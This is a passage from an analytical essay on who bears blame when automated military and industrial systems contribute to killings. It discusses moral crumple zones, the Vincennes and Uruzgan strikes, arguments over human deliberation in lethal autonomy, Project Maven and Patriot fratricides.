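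One such negotiation was over who may fly the aircraft, whose design did not determine whether pilots should be officers or enlisted. The US Army trained enlisted soldiers to operate its drones, but the Air Force at first wanted commissioned officers, as in its other aircraft. Patterson, writing for the Air Force's Air University, argued that flying involves decisions that put lives at risk, and that an officer should answer for them. He cited David Blair of Georgetown University, who objected that enlisted pilots would do the same work as officers without the same pay, authority or honour. But the Air Force was short of drone pilots, and in December 2015 it announced that enlisted airmen could fly the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Enlisted Drone Pilots Coming*.

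The people in these negotiations do not have equal power, and some who shape a weapon's use never take part. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* ends with an anecdote from a teacher of military ethics, whose students learn that they must prevent atrocities. The teacher had also seen the combat simulations that defence consultants use, which contained no civilians but indirectly influence what equipment those students will have. The consultants were "off the hook", while a new lieutenant would feel the full weight of accountability. Leaving civilians out of a simulation is the kind of deliberate or negligent institutional choice that, according to DKI APCSS, causes any accountability gap around military AI. DKI APCSS holds that such gaps are not inherent in the technology.

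Noorman's approach explains how people come to be held responsible. It does not by itself show when a community has blamed the wrong person, because judging that requires a standard independent of the negotiation's outcome.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash so that the driver does not take the full force. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

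Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve opened and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

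Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running. They had also told staff to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission identified systemic problems but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". Here, "human" meant the people in the control room but not those who had designed it.

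Elish's second case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane lost its usual protection against stalling. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. As the nose rose further, the angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The two pilots' control sticks did not move together, so neither could feel that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

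French investigators found that the accident began with the frozen tubes, and they listed training, cockpit feedback and the crew's responses among its causes. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

Elish finds part of the explanation in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But pilots who mostly watch an automatic system get out of practice and become less attentive, so they are poorly prepared to take over in an emergency. Certification doesn't cover the handover, so if the software meets its standard and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only remaining part of the system that could have failed.

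### Where the pattern does not hold

Elish chose two famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so these cases cannot show how often operators take the blame for others. She says she is studying how people perceive blame, particularly in the United States, not who is legally liable. She expects public perceptions to influence official reports and court decisions, but her cases do not measure that influence.

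Elish herself offers a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, a software fault made the machine deliver radiation while indicating that it had not. *The New York Times* blamed a computer error, and patients and their families sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. She adds that the technician could notice the fault only through patients' complaints of pain. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, well-publicised disasters in which the operators knew that something was wrong.

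An airline and an aircraft manufacturer are separate companies, each with a reason to blame the other or the pilots. After a military killing, by contrast, the armed force often owns the equipment, employs the operators and runs the first investigation, so it has reasons not to blame either the equipment or the operators.

### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and missiles and helps a crew attack them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed its findings in a memorandum attached to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*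 (1988).

The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel sharply. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and it did not answer radio warnings. Intelligence officers had warned of an attack that weekend. Under the Navy's rules, captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

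Members of the crew gave Rogers two important pieces of false information. One sailor detected an identification signal that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The sailor had pointed the equipment at the area around the airfield, and it followed a moving target only if someone adjusted it by hand, so it may have picked up another plane. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the identification. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the officer who coordinated tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. It was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. Three others in the room also believed it was descending, and the investigators could not explain the mistake.

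People outside the ship might also have stopped the attack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two American warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Their captains did not challenge the *Vincennes* because they assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information. This was an early example of the excessive trust in automation that now worries critics of AI targeting.

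Crowe's first public account was wrong on several points, as the Los Angeles Times showed in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. He had said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing at a lower speed, inside the corridor. When parts of Fogarty's findings leaked, the blame moved to the sailors who had misread the data. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis, and the leak seemed to clear the system.

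So far this resembles Three Mile Island. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate. But he also recommended changing the design so that the main screen showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he thought a captain should not have to look back and forth between displays for vital information. A system can perform as designed and still make a mistake more likely if its displays make vital information hard to find quickly.

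The Navy did not punish the crew that shot down the airliner. One officer had received an administrative censure, but Crowe recommended cancelling it because he found no culpable conduct and thought publicity had made it impossible to issue the letter as the private lesson it was supposed to be. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that no officer or sailor would face discipline. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, for starting the fight at sea and letting an airliner fly into it. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) called the accident "ultimately the result of the conflict between Iran and Iraq". The United States later paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

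Elish's idea therefore describes the leaked story better than the official outcome. The press put much of the blame on the sailors, but their superiors protected both them and the equipment. The senior officer who cleared them had given the public a false account of the flight.

### The accountability surface

Arthur Holland Michel uses the term "accountability surface" for the degree to which an organisation can hold the people involved in using force to account for undue harm. The concept is useful because it covers both blaming the wrong person and blaming nobody. He adapts the term from cybersecurity, where a computer's "attack surface" is the extent to which hackers can get at it. A well-run army would want its accountability surface to be large, unlike an attack surface, which should be small.

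Holland Michel judges accountability by what armed forces do in practice rather than by their stated rules. Accountability can fall on the wrong person or be too weak, as when a soldier gets only a stern talking-to for a decision that killed several civilians. Adding more people to the process does not necessarily help, because it can worsen the problem of many hands. He advises armed forces to list in advance every way a system or its user might fail, and to ask who would be held accountable for each failure.

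Nobody made such a list for the *Vincennes*, but the inquiry's findings supply much of one.

| What went wrong | Who might have answered for it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A signal from another aircraft may have led the crew to identify an F-14 | The sailor at the equipment; those who designed it to need adjusting by hand | Crowe judged that the error was not critical |
| The crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending | The coordinator; officers who could have checked; the designers of the displays | Crowe recommended better checks and displays |
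| Two nearby ships did not dispute the identification | Their captains | No Navy officer or sailor faced discipline |
| An Aegis cruiser was working close to an airfield, where its long-range radar gave less warning | Those who chose to send one there | Crowe noted that this choice was not a focus of the inquiry |

Aegis probably made accountability easier in one respect. Investigators used its data to establish that the plane was climbing, which contradicted both the crew and Crowe. Without those recordings, investigators might have accepted the crew's account. The accountability surface shrank afterwards, when senior officials decided what the findings meant and who would face consequences. This fits Holland Michel's warning that military accountability already works badly, so protecting the existing system from new technology is not enough.

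His metaphor has no unit of measurement, however, and does not settle whether anyone deserved punishment. Rogers faced a form of accountability within the Navy, because he had to explain himself to people who could have disciplined him, though they decided not to. The families of the dead had no comparable power to question the crew or judge their answers, and they received payment without any admission of liability.

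### Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, Americans had hours to decide whether to strike three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. An aircraft spotted the vehicles before dawn, when a special forces team was near the village of Khod. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed them for more than three hours, while video analysts in Florida watched the same pictures and sent the crew typed messages. The commander on the ground relied on what the crew told him by radio and on intercepted conversations suggesting that the Taliban were gathering fighters. He feared an attack on his team and had the authority to call for a strike.

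The vehicles were carrying civilians. The analysts reported seeing children, but the crew doubted it, and the commander received a description of "adolescents" instead. The convoy had turned away from his team and was miles away when two helicopters fired on it. The pilots stopped when they noticed women among the survivors. Afghan elders counted 23 dead, while American officials gave lower figures.

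Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US Army's investigation, called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence and analysis that suggested the same. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four senior officers and admonished two junior ones. He asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew separately.

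These reprimands reached further up the chain of command than anything after the *Vincennes*, but they were administrative penalties. They also did not address who had arranged for several people to watch the video while the commander heard only a summary. Under that arrangement, one crew's choice of words could lead the commander to decide without taking the children into account.

### When the operator deserves the blame

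The obvious objection to Elish is that some operators do deserve blame, and that talk of complex systems can become their excuse. Talbert and Wolfendale make a version of this argument about American drone campaigns in Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan and elsewhere, saying that describing the accidental killing of civilians as "honest errors" wrongly excuses the people involved and makes such deaths seem inevitable. If every operator's mistake were treated as a fault in the system, operators would have less reason to be careful.

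Elish does not go that far. She describes the Air France pilots as having had enough knowledge and time to correct the stall. She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking was disabled in self-driving mode. But the safety driver was looking down shortly before the impact, and police said she had been streaming a television show. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault for not paying attention, but the company shares the blame because its poor design relied on a person to stay alert while a machine drove.

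A scapegoat carries blame that belongs to others, but can also be partly guilty. An investigator therefore needs to judge what the operator did and then compare it with what everyone else did. Judging the operator depends on the usual conditions for responsibility, which are control, knowledge and the freedom to act differently.

The investigator has to apply these conditions to the moment of the decision. Rogers did not know that the plane was climbing, and checking the report would have taken seconds he thought he did not have. The Predator crew had a warning about children and hours to pass it on accurately. They have a much weaker case for being excused, even if the poor video made the warning uncertain, because they could have said they were unsure.

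Responsibility also depends on earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. An operator who skipped training cannot plead ignorance of what it covered. This applies to supervisors too. In the strike on the farm, the commander allowed forty seconds for each decision, and so cannot treat the operator's haste as the operator's fault alone.

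If most competent people in the operator's place would have made the same mistake, the investigator should look harder at the displays, the orders and the people who chose them. Three others on the *Vincennes* also believed the plane was descending, which suggests the coordinator was not simply careless, although they may have influenced one another. But a mistake that everyone in a unit would make can still be blameworthy. Talbert and Wolfendale say that practices within the US military distort what its members know. If a unit has taught its crews to doubt any report of children, the next crew may well make the same error, and its commanders would then share the blame.

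## Why should a person deliberate before someone is killed?

The Americans who shot down the airliner and attacked the convoy in Uruzgan killed about 300 civilians. A machine that made fewer mistakes might have spared some of them. Anyone who wants a person to deliberate before each killing therefore needs a reason that does not depend on the machine's errors. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to base one on the dignity of the person killed, a soldier's freedom to hold fire, and what systematic killing does to the people who take part.

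### The case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who called lethal autonomy inevitable, also argues that robots could behave better in battle than soldiers do. Soldiers may be terrified, exhausted or grieving for friends, and some take revenge. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote Arkin's claim that designers can build robots without emotions that "cloud their judgment". Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, describes the proposal, in which programmers would translate the law of war and the commander's orders into constraints, and an "ethical governor" would stop the weapon from violating them. A robot could also take risks that nobody would demand of a soldier. If a man reached into his coat, the robot could wait to see what he took out, because the army would lose only equipment if he had a grenade.

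Renic and Schwarz oppose autonomous weapons, but they cite research by Larry Lewis that supports part of the case for them. Lewis found that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Better recognition might prevent such mistakes, although the figure does not show that a machine given the same poor video would have done better.

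Some writers add that machines would spare soldiers the burden of killing. The political theorist Elke Schwarz examines their arguments in the book that Bächle and Bareis edited. Eric Riesen thinks commanders should choose the means that put their soldiers at the least physical, psychological and moral risk, provided those means achieve a good goal without injustice. Duncan MacIntosh would leave some decisions about whom to kill to a machine, because it has no conscience to injure. Schwarz objects that this makes the killer's suffering the main moral problem and neglects the person killed. Her objection does not apply to Arkin's argument, which is about civilians.

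Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill a hundred civilians in a campaign and machines would wrongly kill sixty. An army that insisted on using soldiers would have to justify the forty extra deaths. Asaro replies that a machine that recognised civilians better than any soldier could advise soldiers instead of replacing them. This would prevent many of the extra deaths, but perhaps not all of them. If soldiers dismissed the machine's correct warnings more often than they caught its mistakes, civilians would be safer without the soldiers' judgement.

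### What the attacker owes the target

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, did not think accuracy would settle the matter. According to The Independent, his 2013 report said that robots "should not have the power of life and death over human beings". In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he argued that the right to dignity was at stake as well as the right to life. In his view, a machine's target becomes an object to destroy because there is no person whose humanity the target could appeal to.

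This argument starts from the claim that every human being has a worth that a killer must take into account, even when the killing is lawful. Only someone who understands what it means to lose a life can do that, and a machine does not understand it. So a machine that kills an enemy soldier wrongs that soldier, even if a conscientious officer would have chosen the same target. Unlike the argument from distinction, this argument applies to combatants as well as civilians.

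Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, draws a similar conclusion from how courts work. Defendants have a right to question the rules and how a court applies them, and to have someone consider what they say. Asaro thinks no automated judge could satisfy that right, however well it performed, because human judgement is part of what makes something a system of justice. An attack also decides whether someone keeps their right to life, so he wants a treaty to require "an informed and considered human decision" about the lives at stake in every use of force.

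Asaro says that, besides being present, the person needs time to deliberate and suitable training and information, and must be accountable for the decision. Someone who has to approve a stream of targets quickly may be no better than an automaton, and he considers it unethical to design a system that works this way on purpose. By this standard, the brigade wronged the farming family when it set its time limit, before anyone mistook the pipes for launch tubes.

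The comparison with a court has limits, however. A defendant hears the charge and can answer it, but the law of war lets an army kill enemy soldiers in their sleep because they are soldiers. A gunner who shells a trench ten miles away does not consider the individuals in it, and they cannot appeal to the gunner.

For this kind of reason, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity can justify treating autonomous weapons differently from other weapons. Sharkey (2018) opposes autonomous weapons in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, but agrees that other weapons also compromise dignity. She adds that dignity is an ambiguous concept and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on it alone. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer disagree, and in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* they urge campaigners to put human dignity first.

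Renic and Schwarz accept that a missile burns and tears bodies in the same way whether a person or a machine launches it. They think the wrong lies in how the target is chosen, because people should not be targeted by a system that cannot weigh their moral worth. But people designed that process, and the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues, like Wood, that such weapons only carry out what people have decided. If those people thought hard about the enemy soldiers the weapon would kill, it is unclear why their deliberation should not count.

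The people who decide what an autonomous weapon will attack deliberate about a kind of target, while a soldier on the spot can consider a particular person. A gunner shelling a trench cannot consider a particular person either, so dignity gives no special reason to object to a machine that replaces the gunner. It gives a better reason to object when the machine replaces someone who could see the person targeted and might have noticed something about them.

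### Permission to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, explain why noticing something might matter even when the target is lawful. Both are international lawyers. They assume for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon would follow the law at least as well as soldiers do, and they still find a reason to object. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them.
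2. Soldiers and their commanders can therefore choose not to attack, for any reason or for none that they could explain.
3. An autonomous weapon without human control attacks whatever fits its instructions, so nobody can make that choice once it has found a target.
4. The choice is valuable because it limits the violence of war, lets soldiers keep some control over what they do, and gives the people they target some hope.
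5. Armies therefore need a much stronger justification for using such weapons than the fact that the weapons obey the law.

Their main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot, but he also did not feel like shooting a man who, in that state, looked to him like a fellow creature. The man was a lawful target, and a weapon with perfect recognition would have identified him as a soldier and fired.

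The example suggests that machines lack compassion, but Heller replies that anyone who counts the soldiers who show mercy must also count those who feel none and deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by valuing the choice itself, even if a soldier holds fire on a whim. But the freedom that let Orwell spare the man would also have let him shoot a prisoner. An army that keeps soldiers in control so that they can show mercy also accepts the risk that they will commit crimes.

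However, the argument does not require that the soldier alone control whether the weapon fires. An army could provide a weapon that locks when its software recognises a civilian, and still let the soldier decide whether to fire at anyone else. The software could then prevent some unlawful killings, as Arkin's governor is meant to, and the soldier could still refuse a lawful one, as Orwell did. But some attackers would escape because the soldier hesitated or the software locked the weapon by mistake, and they might go on to kill others.

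The claim that the weapon removes all choice is also too strong. A commander chooses where and when to activate it, and could program it not to fire at anyone running away, even though the law would allow it to. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken their case. But they doubt that programmed mercy would preserve the kind of agency they value, and they see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon. A list of programmed exceptions would probably not have included a man holding up his trousers, but Orwell could decide not to shoot him without having foreseen the situation.

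Their worry about scale is more convincing. Armies have never attacked every lawful target, partly because they lacked the people and ammunition, and partly because people sometimes choose not to attack. If machines removed those limits, a war could become much deadlier without anyone breaking the law. Arkin's comparison would miss this because it counts only civilian deaths.

The argument that human deliberation gives the target hope is weaker. Someone who hears a drone overhead may take comfort from the thought that a human operator might relent. But someone killed without warning has no time to hope, and the comfort comes from believing that a human is watching, whether or not one is.

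Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. Asaro, by contrast, says that no level of performance would justify replacing the human decision.

Shany and Shereshevsky differ from him even more over software that only recommends targets. They say that an operator who feels pressure to follow a recommendation can still formally refuse it, much as courts hold soldiers responsible for crimes they commit under pressure. They accept that such software may have other faults, such as inaccuracy, but think it leaves the operator enough choice that this argument doesn't rule it out. This makes the argument easier to satisfy than its own example suggests. Orwell had the formal power to hold fire, but he could also see the man and what he was doing. The operator in the farm example could reject the truck as a target but could not see anyone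 in it. If the truck had carried a real launcher and a frightened conscript had been driving, the operator would have seen nothing on the screen that gave a reason to spare him.

### Cold violence

Arkin's case assumes that passion is the main cause of atrocities. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history has been orderly and calculated, and that the people who carried it out often felt little about their victims. They say that autonomous weapons are not morally comparable to genocide, but argue that a milder form of the same process can weaken restraint in ordinary war.

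One of their examples is the American war in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense and a former Ford executive, relied heavily on numbers to judge how the war was going. The army counted enemy bodies, which gave units a reason to kill, and many Americans treated anyone in loose black clothes as a possible enemy. Wayne Smith, an American medic, later recalled that the count rewarded killing and corrupted the soldiers' values. This could happen without hatred of the Vietnamese, although some soldiers did hate them.

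To explain such cases, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described how people lose their usual inhibitions against violence. When an authority approves the violence, people stop treating it as their own decision. Routine then divides the work into small tasks, so people rarely have to ask whether it is right. They also come to see the victims as less than human. An intelligence source told the journalist Jeremy Scahill that analysts in the American drone programme called the people they followed "selectors" and stopped using their names.

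Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would strengthen all three effects. Operators would defer to the machine as an authority they could not easily question. Designers, programmers and commanders would each handle part of the killing, and the machine would treat its victims only as patterns in data. Restraint depends on somebody noticing that the person in front of them does not fit the category, and having the power to stop. Renic and Schwarz admit that people often fail to do this, but they object that the machine cannot do it at all.

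A villager might reasonably care more about how often an attacker kills the wrong person than about whether the attacker is capable of moral restraint. A machine without that capacity could still kill fewer civilians than soldiers who have it but seldom use it. The history is also evidence about people, since commanders in Vietnam rewarded units for killing. An army could give a machine the same goal or a much stricter one. The argument from restraint therefore shows that armies should worry about quotas, speed and vocabulary whatever weapons they use. Showing that autonomy makes things worse would also require evidence about how people behave around autonomous weapons.

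Arkin compares the robot with the soldier who would otherwise hold the gun. This leaves out the people who would still choose the robot's targets, its thresholds and the length of the campaign. If using the robot made those people less careful, the army could kill more civilians even though the robot made fewer mistakes per shot. Any count of lives saved would have to include that effect.

### Whose judgement?

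Each argument for deliberation assumes a human being who can look at another person, weigh whether to kill them, and refuse. Heller and others object that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machines with idealized soldiers rather than with the confused and frightened people who fight wars. Scholars in science and technology studies and feminist theory instead doubt that anyone makes decisions independently of machines and institutions.

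In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), the geographer Louise Amoore argues that a human in the loop is not an independent judge, because software has already influenced what that person notices and finds suspicious. The software, in turn, has learned from what other people did. She concludes that there is no untouched human viewpoint to restore. Weber and Suchman similarly criticize the idea of the self-contained individual.

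The political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who writes about gender and race in drone warfare, asks who counts as human in these appeals. Europeans who spoke of humanity often left out the people they colonised. Renic and Schwarz give an example from the Second Boer War, in which British forces cleared the countryside in organised drives and counted the people they killed, captured or wounded as a weekly "bag", as hunters count game. The people who planned this had time to deliberate. The drone crew in Uruzgan also had hours to think and still played down the report of children.

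Orwell held fire because he recognised a man like himself. A soldier who has learned to see the enemy as a different kind of being may not feel that recognition. Mercy that depends on it will be unequal, and an army that relies on its soldiers' discretion may spare the people who resemble them and kill the rest.

This criticism defeats any argument that requires a neutral, self-contained judge, but the arguments for deliberation do not require one. A doctor who reads a scan depends on the scanner, medical training and what the hospital considers normal. The doctor can still notice that the result does not fit the patient, order another test and explain the decision to the family. A judgement that depends on other people and machines can be good or bad, and the person who makes it can often improve it.

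Schwarz takes a similar position. She agrees with Amoore that humans are not the only agents in digital networks, but doubts that ethics has meaning outside human relations. For her, people are moral agents because they are vulnerable to one another and expect others to judge what they do. She draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that institutions can divide people's roles so thoroughly that they lose much of their ability to question what they are doing. MacIntyre still held such people partly responsible, because they had helped to diminish their own agency and benefited from being able to say they did not know.

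When people depend on a machine, the dignity argument therefore no longer supports a guarantee that the target will get an impartial hearing. It still supports a requirement that someone who understands what a death means has enough time and information to consider this one. The discretion argument requires even less, since a biased or moody soldier can also hold fire, though that soldier's mercy may be unfair. The criticism most strengthens the argument from restraint, because that argument already rests on the view that the surrounding system shapes people's judgement.

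If deliberation depends on how people and machines are arranged, as autonomy does, an army cannot secure it just by adding a person. The brigade would also have had to let the operator delay a strike, ask questions and reject a target without damaging their career. These changes would have made it more likely that somebody recognised the pipes, so deliberation and accuracy were both reasons to make them. The two reasons would conflict only if a machine, tested in the places where an army means to use it, killed fewer civilians alone than with a well-informed person who could stop it. Asaro would reject the machine even then. Shany and Shereshevsky's judgement would depend on how many lives it saved, but their argument includes no threshold.

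## Do people still deliberate when targeting is automated?

Armed forces that automate targeting generally say that people still make the decisions. Public evidence about how much those people really decide comes from accident inquiries, journalists' interviews and laboratory experiments, because armed forces keep most of their records secret.

### From a camera to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that would find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, because its drones were recording far more than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir then became the main contractor. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which lets staff go from a sensor reading to an attack on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from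 the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works.

The system gives people different chances to intervene at each step. It combines feeds such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and in 2024 the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources. Software trained to recognise certain objects draws a yellow box around each one it finds, and a person can confirm or reject the label. If someone selects the object as a target, another program ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result.

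| Step | What the software does | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Combines feeds and older records on one map | Decide where to look and check how old a record is |
| Detecting objects | Marks and labels them | Reject a label |
| Choosing a target | Proposes or ranks candidates | Ask who is there, look for other evidence, or drop the target |
| Choosing a weapon | Ranks the options | Pick a smaller weapon, wait, or refuse |
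| Striking | Tracks the target and guides the weapon | Call off the attack, if there is still time |

The third step matters most for the law because someone must judge whether the target is lawful. It is also easy to rush. By the time an officer is comparing how much fuel two aircraft have left, the question of whether the truck is a rocket launcher can seem settled.

CSIS argues that the system speeds up decisions without making them less careful. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, they could have much more time to think. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. But that comparison covers output and staffing, not how many targets were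 wrong. A commander can use the time saved to examine each target for longer or to attack more of them.

### Hitting the wrong person precisely

Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, argues that claims about accurate weapons confuse whether a missile hits the object someone aimed it at with whether that object was a legitimate target. Better guidance only helps the missile hit what it is aimed at, so an army with accurate missiles can still hit the wrong person.

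Her evidence includes American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 3,341 deaths. It identified 52 of the dead as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. The remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters, were classed as "other". Many of them may have been fighters. But a government that calls its strikes precise ought to be able to say whom it killed, and there is no public record of who most of these people were.

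A 2019 strike in Syria shows the same difficulty with Maven itself. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, Barakat, the three men inside were farm labourers going home from an olive press. Two of them died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody found out who was in it before the attack.

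Suchman's stronger claim, that no technology can solve the problem of identification, goes too far. Some misidentifications happen when an army already has the right information but the people identifying the target don't, and software can help them find it. People did not identify targets well before Maven either. Suchman cites Jon Lindsay's study of a special operations task force in Iraq, whose targeting process mostly confirmed what its members already believed.

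Recorded civilian deaths from alleged American strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, which gives little support to the hope that it would reduce them. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), summarising Shabibi's findings, reports that the monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Most of the increase in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes, although the share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely says which attacks used AI, so the figures cannot show that the software made things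 worse.

### The Patriot crews

Operators had lost much of their role long before modern AI. The Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it destroyed a British Tornado and, in early April, an American F-18, killing three airmen in total. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, note that Patriot made only 11 engagements in that operation, so almost a fifth hit friendly aircraft.

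Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. In automatic mode, once the operators have made the system ready, it can fire without further action from them. They can veto a launch but have only seconds to do so.

The software classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The British inquiry found that the criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, rather than just the threat known to exist in Iraq. The aircraft also failed to answer an electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training.

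The US Army already knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and that its identification equipment performed badly in exercises. According to Bode and Watts, the Army treated the misclassification as a software problem that engineers would soon fix, and did not properly warn the crews. It had also cut their training after the 1991 Gulf War, when officials credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia. That figure helped build the reputation of the system the lieutenant was taught to trust, but a congressional report later put Patriot's overall success rate against Scuds below 9%.

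Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's work on keeping Patriot crews alert after these accidents, writes that automation turned operators from controllers into monitors. Like the airline pilots Elish discusses, monitors have trouble staying alert. Major General Michael Vane called the job "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic" (quoted in Breaking Defense). American law had required an "affirmative human decision" before such a system used lethal force, but nobody had defined the phrase, and Hawley thought the Army could satisfy it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

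Bode and Watts argue that the problem extends beyond one badly managed weapon. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems. They catalogued 28 types and found that, as designers automated more tasks, people moved from active control to passive supervision. They argue that armies came to regard this small role as normal without any government openly defending it. In their book on autonomous weapons, Bode and Huelss argue more generally that the way armies use weapons can create norms, meaning shared understandings of what is appropriate, outside any treaty negotiation. Armies may therefore have already settled in practice how much human control is enough by the time diplomats discuss it.

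Bode and Watts studied systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, so their cases cannot show how often an alert operator prevented a mistake. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains the 2003 accidents differently, attributing them to the way the Army bought and developed the software, with too little contact between the contractors and the soldiers who would use it. The two explanations are compatible, since contractors who had watched a young crew at work might have designed a better display. Missile defence is also an unusually hard case, because a crew facing an incoming missile cannot choose how fast to decide, whereas an army attacking people in their homes largely sets its own pace.

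### Twenty seconds

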